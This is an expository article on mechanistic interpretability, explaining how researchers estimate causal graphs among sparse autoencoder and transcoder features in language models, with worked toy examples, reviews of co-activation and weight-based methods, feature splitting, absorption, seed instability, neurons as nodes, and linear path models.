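# Estimating causal graphs among sparse autoencoder features in language models

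## Features, layers and the model's own wiring

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. As it runs, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which a person cannot read directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents one of those lists as a few active *features* from a dictionary of thousands. Many features have a clear meaning. For example, one is active on apostrophes, another on court cases, and another on Polish surnames. A feature graph connects such features with arrows, each representing a claim that one feature influences another.

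A causal graph of features is meant to show whether one feature's activation caused another's. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested a small model on sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the grammatical next word is "have", not "has". Suppose a feature for plural nouns is active on "secretaries", and a feature favouring plural verbs is active on "cars" in a later layer. The first may have caused the second. But "cars" is also plural and could have activated the verb feature on its own, or something else in the sentence could have activated both. A record of which features were active together does not show which of these happened.

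### The residual stream and the order of computation

The model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In GPT-2 Medium, an early open model from OpenAI, the vector has 1,024 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (24 in GPT-2 Medium). The model then uses the final vector at each token to compute a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. One run through the stack is a *forward pass*.

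Most interpretability researchers describe this architecture, the transformer, in terms that come from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a *residual stream*, which is the running sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. A layer reads from the stream, computes something, and writes the result back by adding it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set this out in two equations. With h(ℓ, t) for the stream that enters layer ℓ at token t, and m(ℓ, t) for the stream halfway through the layer, they are:

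m(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ, t) + Σ attn( h(ℓ, t); h(ℓ, 1…t) ), summed over the attention heads of layer ℓ

h(ℓ+1, t) = m(ℓ, t) + MLP( m(ℓ, t) )

The first line is the attention block. Each of its heads gives a weight to every token from the start of the text up to and including t, and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads from those tokens' streams to token t's stream. The second line is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, a bank of nonlinear units, or neurons, that works on one token's stream at a time. So attention carries information between tokens, and the MLP processes it within a token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same division of labour.

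Because the residual stream is a sum, layer 20 can still read whatever layer 3 added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it by adding its negative. So an arrow in a feature graph can skip layers. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do perform this kind of cancellation.

The equations also determine which features can influence which others. The stream entering layer ℓ+1 at token t depends only on the streams entering layer ℓ at tokens 1 to t. A feature of the stream at layer 8 on the fifth token can therefore influence only features at layer 9 and above, on the fifth token and later ones. It cannot influence another feature of the layer-8 stream, on any token, because the model computes all of those from the layer below. Some models, including the Pythia family, run the two blocks of a layer in parallel from the same input, which changes the second equation but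 not the order between layers.

The only loop from a late layer back to an early one runs through the text the model generates, because each token it produces becomes input to the next forward pass. This loop does not arise on a fixed prompt, where the researcher supplies every token in advance.

### Encoding an activation

Neurons are difficult to use as the graph's nodes because a typical neuron is active for several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from one proposed explanation, *superposition*, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions and so has to assign them to overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, so superposition is useful only if few features are active at once. Dimensions are scarce in the residual stream, since an MLP block typically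 has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

If only a few features are active at a time, a network can learn to pick them out. An SAE takes an activation vector h and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z has one entry per feature, the feature's activation on that token, and σ is a function that leaves most entries at zero. The vector ĥ is the attempted reconstruction of h. Each feature has a row of W_enc, which determines when it is active, and a column of W_dec, which is its direction in the model's activation space. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe the row as reading from the stream and the column as writing to it, and stress that these are separate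 operations. Cunningham and colleagues had used one matrix for both. A dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Marks and colleagues use 64 features per dimension, which gives 32,768 features per dictionary for the 512-dimensional Pythia-70M.

For example, let h = (3.2, 4.1), and let the dictionary hold three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the rows of W_enc be the same three vectors, with b_enc = (−3, −4, −0.2) and b_dec = 0. Before σ is applied, the third feature's value is 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 4.1 − 0.2 = 5.0, and the first two features' values are 0.2 and 0.1. The feature activations then depend on σ.

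| Rule for σ | z | ĥ | Error h − ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (negative values become zero) | (0.2, 0.1, 5.0) | (3.2, 4.1) | (0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.15 | (0.2, 0, 5.0) | (3.2, 4.0) | (0, 0.1) |
| TopK with k = 1 | (0, 0, 5.0) | (3.0, 4.0) | (0.2, 0.1) |

Plain ReLU reconstructs h perfectly here but leaves every feature active, so researchers who use it add a penalty in training. They minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) and λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is 5.3λ for the code in the first row and 0.05 + 5.0λ for the code in the last row, so the last row has the lower loss when λ exceeds one sixth. The penalty also increases with the size of each activation, so it shrinks the activations that survive.

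JumpReLU zeroes activations below a threshold learned separately for each feature, while TopK keeps only the k largest activations. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models select an output language, uses JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma and TopK dictionaries for Qwen and Llama.

The last column of the table is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Manipulating features cannot change this error, so *Language Defaults Before Content* treats the relative fidelity, 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖/‖h‖, as a bound on what a feature-level analysis can establish. For the TopK row it is about 0.96. The error can be larger in real dictionaries, and Marks and colleagues report that it accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance in theirs. Even a small share of the variance can strongly affect the model's performance. When they removed the residual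 stream's error terms from their circuits, performance suffered severely, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

A comparison described by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position* supports the same conclusion. On 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations of the same model, Gemma-2-9B. Peng and colleagues suggest that the SAE's reconstruction carries less information than the original activations. They still defend SAEs as a way to find concepts that nobody specified beforehand, which is what a feature graph uses them for.

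### Transcoders

A *transcoder* describes a step in the model's computation, rather than a state as an SAE does. Its equations look the same as an SAE's, but it is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. The error term in training is therefore ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. A good transcoder can replace the block. Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, rating each without knowing its origin. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, so transcoder features seem to be no harder to interpret.

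The version just described is a per-layer transcoder. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. Work on feature graphs uses both kinds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each, and changes a feature by adding W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP's output, where z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the change.

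### Why a known network still needs an estimated graph

A researcher who has a model's weights can record every activation, and the same prompt produces the same activations each time, apart from rounding. The researcher can also read off the causal graph for the network's own parts, because the two equations above, with the weights filled in, give a complete causal account of the forward pass. However, that account consists of billions of multiplications, which nobody can follow.

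A graph over features is readable, but the model's forward pass never computes the feature activations z. Researchers compute them separately with a dictionary trained after the model, and a different dictionary size or sparsity setting would have produced different features. Whether features are the right nodes at all is a separate question. To connect the feature graph to the model's own computation, Marks and colleagues write each activation as its reconstruction from features plus an error, h = ĥ + (h − ĥ), and treat both parts as steps in the computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows them, splicing the SAEs into the forward pass of Gemma-2-2B and holding each error at its value on the original input. This guarantees the original output only if nothing in the run is changed. When an experimenter alters a feature, the errors at later layers stay fixed in the spliced model,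 whereas they would have shifted in the real one.

The computation between features is also nonlinear, so an arrow may have no single strength. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the activations of two earlier features, each either 0 or 1. Changing a from 0 to 1 has no effect when b is 0 and raises the output by 1 when b is 1. Both effects are exact, so anyone who wants a single strength must choose which inputs to average over. Dunefsky and colleagues raise this problem with their surname feature. An experiment on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames drives a later feature, but on other prompts English surnames might drive it just as well, or the Polish feature might be active while the later one is not.

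The number of features makes estimating the graph even harder. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example differ in activation between the original input and its altered counterpart. Even the lower figure gives some 57 million pairs, before the order of computation rules any out. Testing every pair by experiment is possible in principle but infeasible, so researchers approximate the effects, select a subset to test, or fit a statistical model to recorded activations.

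### Interventions and two borrowed terms

*Ablation* means setting a feature's activation to zero, or to its average, during a run of the model. *Steering* means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. In the example above, zeroing the third feature subtracts 5.0 × (0.6, 0.8) from h and leaves (0.2, 0.1). Adding twice the feature's direction to h instead gives (4.4, 5.7).

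Ablating a feature can affect the model's output in ways that make sense. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that is active on apostrophes, the next token whose logit fell most was "s". Liu and Deng ran a broader test on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ablated features whose directions pointed to a coherent group of output words, and compared each with a control feature that pointed to no such group. Each control came from the same layer, had a matched norm and was active at the same position. The logit of the expected word moved by a median of 0.8 to 7.1 across layers for the features with a coherent group, and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

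These results concern a feature's effect on the model's output. A distinction from neuroimaging can also be applied to the effects of one feature on another. *Functional connectivity* is statistical association between the activity of two brain regions, and *effective connectivity* is the influence one region exerts on another, as estimated under a causal model. Similarly, two features that are both active on French text are functionally connected even if neither influences the other.

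*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) links features in different layers when they are active together, discards features that are active too often to be informative, and groups the rest into connected components. It then intervenes on the components and finds that, for most of the concepts and relations it tests, only a few components have a significant causal effect.

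### Where the work came from

Researchers have traced features to other features since they first applied SAEs to language models. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues took a feature for text inside parentheses and searched the previous layers for the features that caused it to activate. In 2024, Marks and colleagues extended this to whole feature circuits. They found that fewer than 100 nodes (features and error terms) accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. Researchers also began using transcoders to study circuits that year.

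Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. These graphs trace a model's computation on a single prompt through cross-layer transcoder features. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features. When transcoders replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer test model, it chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. They also warn that even a version corrected to match the original's output exactly may use different mechanisms.

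The newest approach estimates the graph statistically from recorded activations, and includes the coactivation study of 2025 and several papers from 2026. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) learns circuits over the SAE features of GPT-2 small and reports, for example, a feature in layer 9 that merges the concepts of two features in layer 8. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, fit a linear causal model to 64 features of GPT-2 Medium and obtain graphs of 226 to 260 arrows. They acknowledge that transformer computation is highly nonlinear and that they use only one layer, the twelfth. All 64 features come from the same activation vector in that layer, an average over the prompt's tokens, and the model computes none of them from any other, so the arrows cannot describe one feature acting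 on another within the forward pass.

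## What the nodes and arrows of a feature graph stand for

Papers draw at least six different quantities as an arrow from one feature to another. A small linear example shows how far apart they can be. Let A, B and C be transcoder features at layers 1, 2 and 3 on the same token, with

B = 2A + u

C = 0.5B − A + v

Here u and v stand for everything B and C receive from the rest of the model. A influences C along two routes. The route through B has strength 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the direct route has strength −1. Both are active on every prompt, and they cancel exactly.

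### Six quantities behind one arrow

Suppose that on some prompt A = 3, u = 1 and v = 5, so that B = 7 and C = 5.5. If a researcher ablates A and lets the model run on, B falls to 1 but C stays at 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. Ablation of this kind measures the *total effect*, the change in a later feature when everything in between can change too. Here the total effect of A on C is zero, so plain ablation shows no arrow from A to C.

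Measuring the *direct effect* requires a second intervention. If the researcher ablates A while holding B at 7, C rises to 8.5. Removing three units of A raises C by 3, so the direct effect is −1 per unit. This number depends on which features are in the graph. If the dictionary had no feature for B, the researcher could not hold B fixed, and the direct effect of A on C would be 0 even though the model was the same.

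A *weight-based connection* can be computed without a prompt. It is the dot product of A's decoder direction and C's encoder direction, which gives the amount that one unit of A adds to C's input through the residual stream. In the example it is −1. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply such a dot product by the earlier feature's activation to get that feature's contribution on a particular prompt, which is −3 for A here.

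*Co-activation* is a correlation over many tokens or prompts, the counterpart of functional connectivity in neuroimaging. Substituting the first equation into the second gives C = 0.5u + v. If A, u and v vary independently, each with variance 1, then C does not correlate with A. The correlation of A with B is 0.89, but that of B with C is only 0.20, because A's direct effects on B and C have opposite signs.

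A *regression coefficient* comes from the same recordings. Regressing C on both A and B recovers −1 for A and 0.5 for B. Regressing C on B alone gives 0.1, because that regression omits A, a confounder (a common cause of B and C). The next section covers how to estimate these coefficients.

The *effect on the output* measures how much a feature changes the model's output, rather than how much it changes later features. Suppose a logit equals 3C + B. One more unit of A raises B by 2 and leaves C unchanged, so it raises the logit by 2, even though ablating A has no effect on C.

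| Quantity | A → B | B → C | A → C | Held fixed | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation (correlation) | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0 | Nothing | A sample of tokens or prompts |
| Weight-based connection | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | Nothing, as the model does not run | The network, whatever the prompt |
| Regression coefficient | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | The other predictors, statistically | A sample of tokens or prompts |
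| Direct effect | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | All other features in the graph | One prompt, or an average over several |
| Total effect | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | The prompt and all that A does not influence | One prompt, or an average over several |
| Effect on the logit | A: 2 | B: 2.5 | C: 3 | As for the total effect | One prompt, or an average over several |

The weight, the regression coefficient and the direct effect agree here only because the example is linear and leaves out no common cause. Real features have thresholds. If u were −2, B would start at 4, and ablating A would lower it to 0, where the threshold stops it. C would then go from 4 to 5. The two routes no longer cancel on that prompt, so ablation does show an arrow from A to C. An average over prompts mixes prompts where the routes cancel with prompts where they don't.

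The choice of dictionary also limits which arrows can exist. Each transcoder feature makes a separate contribution to the residual stream, so a feature in layer 1 can have a direct arrow to one in layer 3. An SAE on the residual stream describes the whole stream at one layer, and the stream at layer 3 depends on layer 1 only through the stream at layer 2. Holding every layer-2 feature and error term fixed on every token therefore removes any effect of layer-1 features on layer 3. In a graph of residual-stream SAE features, an arrow that skips a layer must stand for a total effect or for a route through something the graph leaves out.

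### Graphs built from co-activation

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (presented at ACL in July 2026), Ruixuan Deng, Xiaoyang Hu and colleagues built graphs from correlations and then intervened on the graphs' features. They ran Gemma 2 2B with a 16,384-feature SAE at each layer and kept every feature that was among the five most active on any token of the prompt. They drew an arrow from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next whenever the two activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. Each graph therefore describes one prompt, and each correlation is computed from a few dozen tokens.

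With sparse features and so few tokens, a correlation of 0.9 mostly means that two features are active on the same tokens. On a 30-token prompt, two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of 1, however strong each one is. If one of them is equally active on a second token, the correlation drops to 0.69 and the arrow disappears. Because the residual stream carries information forward between layers, many of the pairs that pass may represent the same information in two dictionaries. In the toy example, the rule would draw no arrows, because A and B fall just below the threshold and A and C are not in adjacent layers.

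The researchers then removed features that are active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large corpus, and split the rest into connected components. They ablated each component by zeroing all its features, and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. When prompted for the capital of China, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the China component ablated, its top answers were "Madrid" (39%) and "Warsaw" (10%). With the component for capital cities ablated instead, "the" came first at 12%, followed by "China" and "Beijing" at under 7% each.

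To steer the model, Ruixuan Deng and colleagues ablated the components for what the prompt asked and amplified others. Ablating China and amplifying Nigeria, for example, should make the model answer a question about China's capital with "Abuja". They wrote the test questions in a different form from the prompts that had supplied the components. Gemma 2 2B had answered every question in the three tasks correctly before any intervention, and steering then produced the intended wrong answer at these rates:

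| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts (10 countries; capital, currency, language) | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation (11 words; Spanish, French, German) | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes (8 verbs; 5 relations, such as past tense) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The low figure for verb relations combines an 81% success rate for steering towards "first letter" with no successes for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. The verb components were also the least specific. Ablating them cut accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks, while ablating the country components left accuracy at 100% on verbs and 93% on translation.

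These results are strong evidence for the components as groups of features but much weaker evidence for the arrows, because the interventions acted on whole components and measured the model's answer. No test ablated the feature at the tail of an arrow and measured the feature at its head. A method that produced the same groups without any arrows would have scored just as well.

Two further details limit what can be concluded from these numbers. The researchers chose by hand which components stood for each concept, and for the country facts they chose those whose ablation changed the answers most systematically, so some of the success reflects the selection. When they manipulated features, they also replaced the layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error, so the intervention altered more than the chosen features.

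When they used only the most influential feature for each country or relation instead of a component, success on the country facts fell to 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both. They conclude that concepts are spread over groups of features. That may well be right, but a component can span nearly every layer while a single feature acts at one, so the comparison changes the number of layers as well as the number of features. Steering on the translation task worked only about 27% of the time with transcoders in place of SAEs.

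### Graphs built from weights

A researcher can also draw a feature graph without running the model. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) compares the decoder directions of features in successive layers. A high cosine similarity suggests that a feature has persisted from one layer to the next, and a feature with no close match earlier in the model seems to be new in its layer.

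Comparing decoder directions can trace a feature through the layers, but it misses a feature that affects a different one. Suppose feature A's decoder direction is (1, 0), and feature C's encoder and decoder directions are (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0, so the graph has no arrow between A and C. But the dot product of A's decoder direction and C's encoder direction is −1, so A directly suppresses C. An arrow from a plural-noun feature to a plural-verb feature, like those in the subject-verb circuits of Marks and colleagues, could be missing for the same reason.

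Liu and Deng take a different route, through attention. An attention head compares a *query* from the token doing the reading with a *key* from each token it might read, and attends most where the two match. They project feature i's decoder direction into a head's query space in the next layer and feature j's into its key space, which gives vectors q and k, and compute

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

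where d is the number of dimensions the head works in. A high score means that a token where i is active will tend to attend to a token where j is active. So this arrow joins two features of the same layer on different tokens, and it concerns where the head looks. It does not cover what the head then copies across, which depends on other weights, or which later feature becomes active as a result.

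They tested the scores by ablation. They chose features that directed more than 95% of their simulated attention to ten other features in at least one head, and compared each with a control feature active on the same token of the same prompt. Ablating the chosen feature changed the head's attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating the control, depending on the layer and model. For features that attract attention, the ratio was 9 to 37. The counts of such features in Gemma 2 also rose and fell every two layers, matching that model's alternation between local and full attention, so the weights seem to carry information about how the model uses its features.

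Those tests removed one feature at a time, on the prompt where it was most active, so they are stronger evidence for a feature's role than for the arrow between a particular pair. The simulated attention also lets every feature in the dictionary compete at once. In a real prompt, only the tokens present compete, and two features with a high score may never occur in the same text.

In any graph built from weights, a weight gives the strength of a connection when both nodes are active, but data is needed to tell whether they ever are. For SAE features in successive layers, a dot product also captures only what passes directly through the residual stream. It leaves out the nonlinear computation in the MLP and attention block between them, which is usually what the graph is meant to explain.

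### Splitting and absorption

All these arrows depend on the nodes being sound, and *feature splitting* is one reason to doubt that they are. A larger dictionary adds new features, but it also often divides the features of a smaller one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. A single San Francisco feature in the dictionary of about 1 million features corresponded to two features in the 4 million dictionary and eleven in the 34 million dictionary.

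Splitting a feature can make an arrow disappear from the graph. Suppose B in the toy example splits into eleven features, each active on a different eleventh of the prompts. The active one still receives weight 2 from A, but A's average effect on each feature over all prompts is 2/11, or about 0.18. A researcher who keeps only arrows stronger than 0.5 would delete all eleven arrows and conclude that A has no effect through B, although that effect is as strong as before. Grouping features into components, as Ruixuan Deng and colleagues do, can fix this if the grouping rule puts those eleven features in the same component.

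*Feature absorption* does more harm, because the feature's label looks right but the feature is inactive on some inputs the label covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found features that seemed to represent "this word starts with S" but were inactive on some S words, such as "short". On those words, a feature for the specific word was active and carried the first-letter information instead. They looked for the effect in hundreds of SAEs, and their results suggest that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity is not enough to remove it.

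The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the direction for the rest of what is specific to "short" is (0, 1), so that the activation on "short" is (1, 1). Two separate features reconstruct it perfectly with activations that sum to 2, while a single "short" feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) does so with an activation of 1.41. The single feature gives a lower training loss, so training tends to include the "starts with S" direction in the "short" feature.

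Absorption moves arrows to the wrong place. Suppose a later feature prepares the answer "S" when the model has to spell a word. On most words, its input comes from the "starts with S" feature. On "short", its input comes from the feature for that word, and ablating "starts with S" has no effect. Averaging over prompts would therefore understate the arrow from "starts with S" to the later feature. The "starts with S" and "short" features would also never be active together, so a statistical method might draw a negative arrow between them, although the model represents both properties on that token.

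Feature labels are also a weak point. Ruixuan Deng and colleagues extracted components from prompts about Spain, but none contained a feature whose published description mentioned Spain. Some components for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. Liu and Deng tested whether a feature's direction points to a coherent group of output words. On average across layers, about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 dictionaries passed this test, so most nodes in a graph of these features would have no obvious name based on their output words.

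### Dictionaries from different seeds

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and compared the resulting dictionaries. For an MLP of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, dictionaries trained from different seeds shared only 30% of their features.

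When features fail to recur across training runs, a graph is affected more than a list of features, because an arrow can recur only if both of its features do. If 30% of features recur, each independently of the others, only 9% of arrows and under 3% of three-feature paths can appear in the second graph. The real figures could be higher, since the features in a strong circuit may be more stable than the rest. Still, a published feature graph from a single dictionary doesn't show which of its nodes would reappear after a second training run.

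Xiangchen Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, argues that researchers should check whether two dictionaries agree before they estimate any causal structure. He counts them as agreeing if each feature in one matches a feature in the other, apart from differences in order and scale. He recommends a measure called PW-MCC, which pairs features across the dictionaries and averages the similarity of the pairs. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reported a score of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language-model activations.

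That is more encouraging than 30%. The two papers also disagree about method. Song favours TopK, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because the 30% is a count and the 0.80 is an average. An average of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a fairly good match, or that four in five have a perfect match and the rest have none. In the second case, a graph would be missing a fifth of its nodes and every arrow attached to them.

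Even when features in two dictionaries match perfectly, their activations can differ in scale. If feature B's activations are twice as large in the second dictionary, the arrow from A to B goes from 2 to 4 and the arrow from B to C goes from 0.5 to 0.25, but the strength of the whole route is still 1. Comparing raw arrow strengths between dictionaries, or ranking the arrows of one graph by size, therefore requires a common scale for the features.

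### Neurons as nodes

A dictionary would be unnecessary if the model's own neurons made good nodes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that they mostly do. His earlier research had helped establish the opposite view. He now thinks that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that appear to have several meanings, and that researchers can study a network directly without first training an SAE. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

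Cammarata's leading example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as a case of unrelated concepts sharing one neuron, but he now describes it as a detector of V shapes. He also reports that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in newer architectures of the same size trained on the same data, compared with almost none in the original. He attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones. One neuron began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

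The figures for language models are preliminary. In his blog review of the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open model. About 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (*Hindustan Times*, 2026) reports that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons were interpretable, compared with 1.7% when Cammarata worked on the same model in 2023. Sampling error on the 70% is only about four points either way. The tools and the standard for counting a neuron as interpretable add far more uncertainty, and Mowshowitz warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly.

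According to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, mainly objects that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said that several of its examples still looked mixed to him. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the cat neuron does still detect both cats and cars, which share a V shape. Whether that counts as one meaning or two depends on how broad a description the reader will accept.

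Other reactions varied widely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*. Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI employees, but The Information (2026) reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, which is a reason to give that praise less weight. Outsiders have little they can use to check the language-model figures until Goodfire releases the technical companion paper it has promised.

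If Cammarata is right, graphs over neurons would avoid several of the problems above. The model computes neuron activations in its forward pass, so there is no reconstruction error and no dictionary whose size or seed could change the nodes. Ablating a neuron changes a quantity the model itself uses. But neurons exist only in the MLP blocks, so a graph would still need a way to represent what attention moves between tokens.

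The arrows would be no simpler. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes Cammarata as saying that he now thinks of neurons "more as control flow", with many of them acting as gates on a region of the network. A gate's effect depends on its input, so a single number on an arrow describes it badly. In the *Hindustan Times* article, Nanda raises the related worry that a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron, and that explaining each one separately would not reveal this.

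The other obstacle to using neurons as nodes is the size of the graph. In the subject-verb circuits of Marks and colleagues, a graph over neurons needed many times more nodes than one over features. Cammarata's claim is about what individual neurons mean, but a graph of more than a thousand nodes is hard to follow even if each has a clear label. Their comparison used Pythia-70M, and Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower and more recognisable neurons, so the same test on a model like Qwen3-32B could give a different result.

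## Path models and structural equations over features

A regression coefficient estimates a direct effect only under a causal model. The usual choice is a *structural equation model*, a set of equations that express each variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term. If the functions are linear and the researcher has measured every variable except the error terms, the model is a *path model*, and the coefficient on each direct cause is a *path coefficient*.

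Chen and Pearl, in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, credit the geneticist Sewall Wright with introducing path diagrams in 1921 to estimate causal influences from animal breeding data. When critics accused him of extracting causes from correlations, he answered that his conclusions came from correlations combined with causal assumptions. Causal conclusions from a path model fitted to recorded feature activations also require both.

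### The equations and the correlations they imply

For a list x of feature activations, each measured from its average, a path model is

x = **A**ᵀx + ε

The bold **A** is a matrix, not the feature A. Its entry in row i and column j is the path coefficient from feature i to feature j, or zero if there is no arrow. The superscript ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ε holds one error per feature. A *path diagram* draws the same model with an arrow for each nonzero coefficient. *Linear Models* (Pearl, 2013) treats each equation as an assignment, in which the right-hand side determines the left. With B = 2A + u, raising A by 1 raises B by 2, but raising B does not change A.

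Solving for x gives x = (I − **A**ᵀ)⁻¹ε, where I is the identity matrix. If Ψ is the covariance matrix of the errors, then the covariance matrix of the features is

Σ = (I − **A**ᵀ)⁻¹ Ψ (I − **A**)⁻¹

Fitting the model means choosing **A** and Ψ so that Σ is close to the covariances in the recordings. In *Algebraic Problems in Structural Equation Modeling*, Drton (2016) defines a linear model as the set of covariance matrices that the formula for Σ can produce.

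In a graph without loops, the inverse is a finite sum, I + **A** + **A**² + …, in which each term covers paths one arrow longer than the term before. The sum ends because, as *A matrix algebra for graphical statistical models* (2024) notes, one can rearrange such a matrix so that all its nonzero entries lie on one side of the diagonal. In the earlier example, where B = 2A + u and C = 0.5B − A + v, the inverse's entry from A to C adds the direct effect of −1 to the effect of 1 through B, which gives the same total effect of 0 as before.

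Wright's tracing rule gives the covariance of two variables without any matrices:

1. List every path between the two variables that visits no variable twice and contains no *collider*, a variable at which two arrowheads meet. A path may run against the arrows.
2. Multiply the coefficients along each path, and multiply the result by the variance of the path's root, the variable that all its arrows lead away from.
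3. Add up the results.

Two paths join B and C in the example. The direct path has root B, whose variance is 5, so it contributes 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The path B ← A → C has root A, whose variance is 1, so it contributes 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2. The covariance is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation of 0.20 found earlier. *Regression Identifiability and Edge Interventions in Linear Structural Equation Models* (2022) traces the proof to a 1934 paper by Wright.

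If all variables are standardised to variance 1, there is no need to multiply by the root's variance. A standardised path coefficient is the raw one multiplied by the standard deviation of the feature at the arrow's tail and divided by that of the feature at its head. *Methods and formulas for sem*, from the manual for the statistics package Stata, gives direct and total effects in both raw and standardised form. Standardising removes the arbitrary scale of each dictionary, but it makes the coefficient depend on the prompts. The arrow from A to B has a standardised coefficient of 0.89, which rises to 0.97 on prompts where A's standard deviation is twice as large, although the network's weights are the same.

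### One regression per feature

A language model's layer order fixes the direction of causation between features in different layers, which path analysts in other fields have to argue for. Entries of **A** for arrows within a layer or back to an earlier one must be zero, so sorting the features by layer makes the matrix *block triangular*, with one block of coefficients for each pair of an earlier and a later layer.

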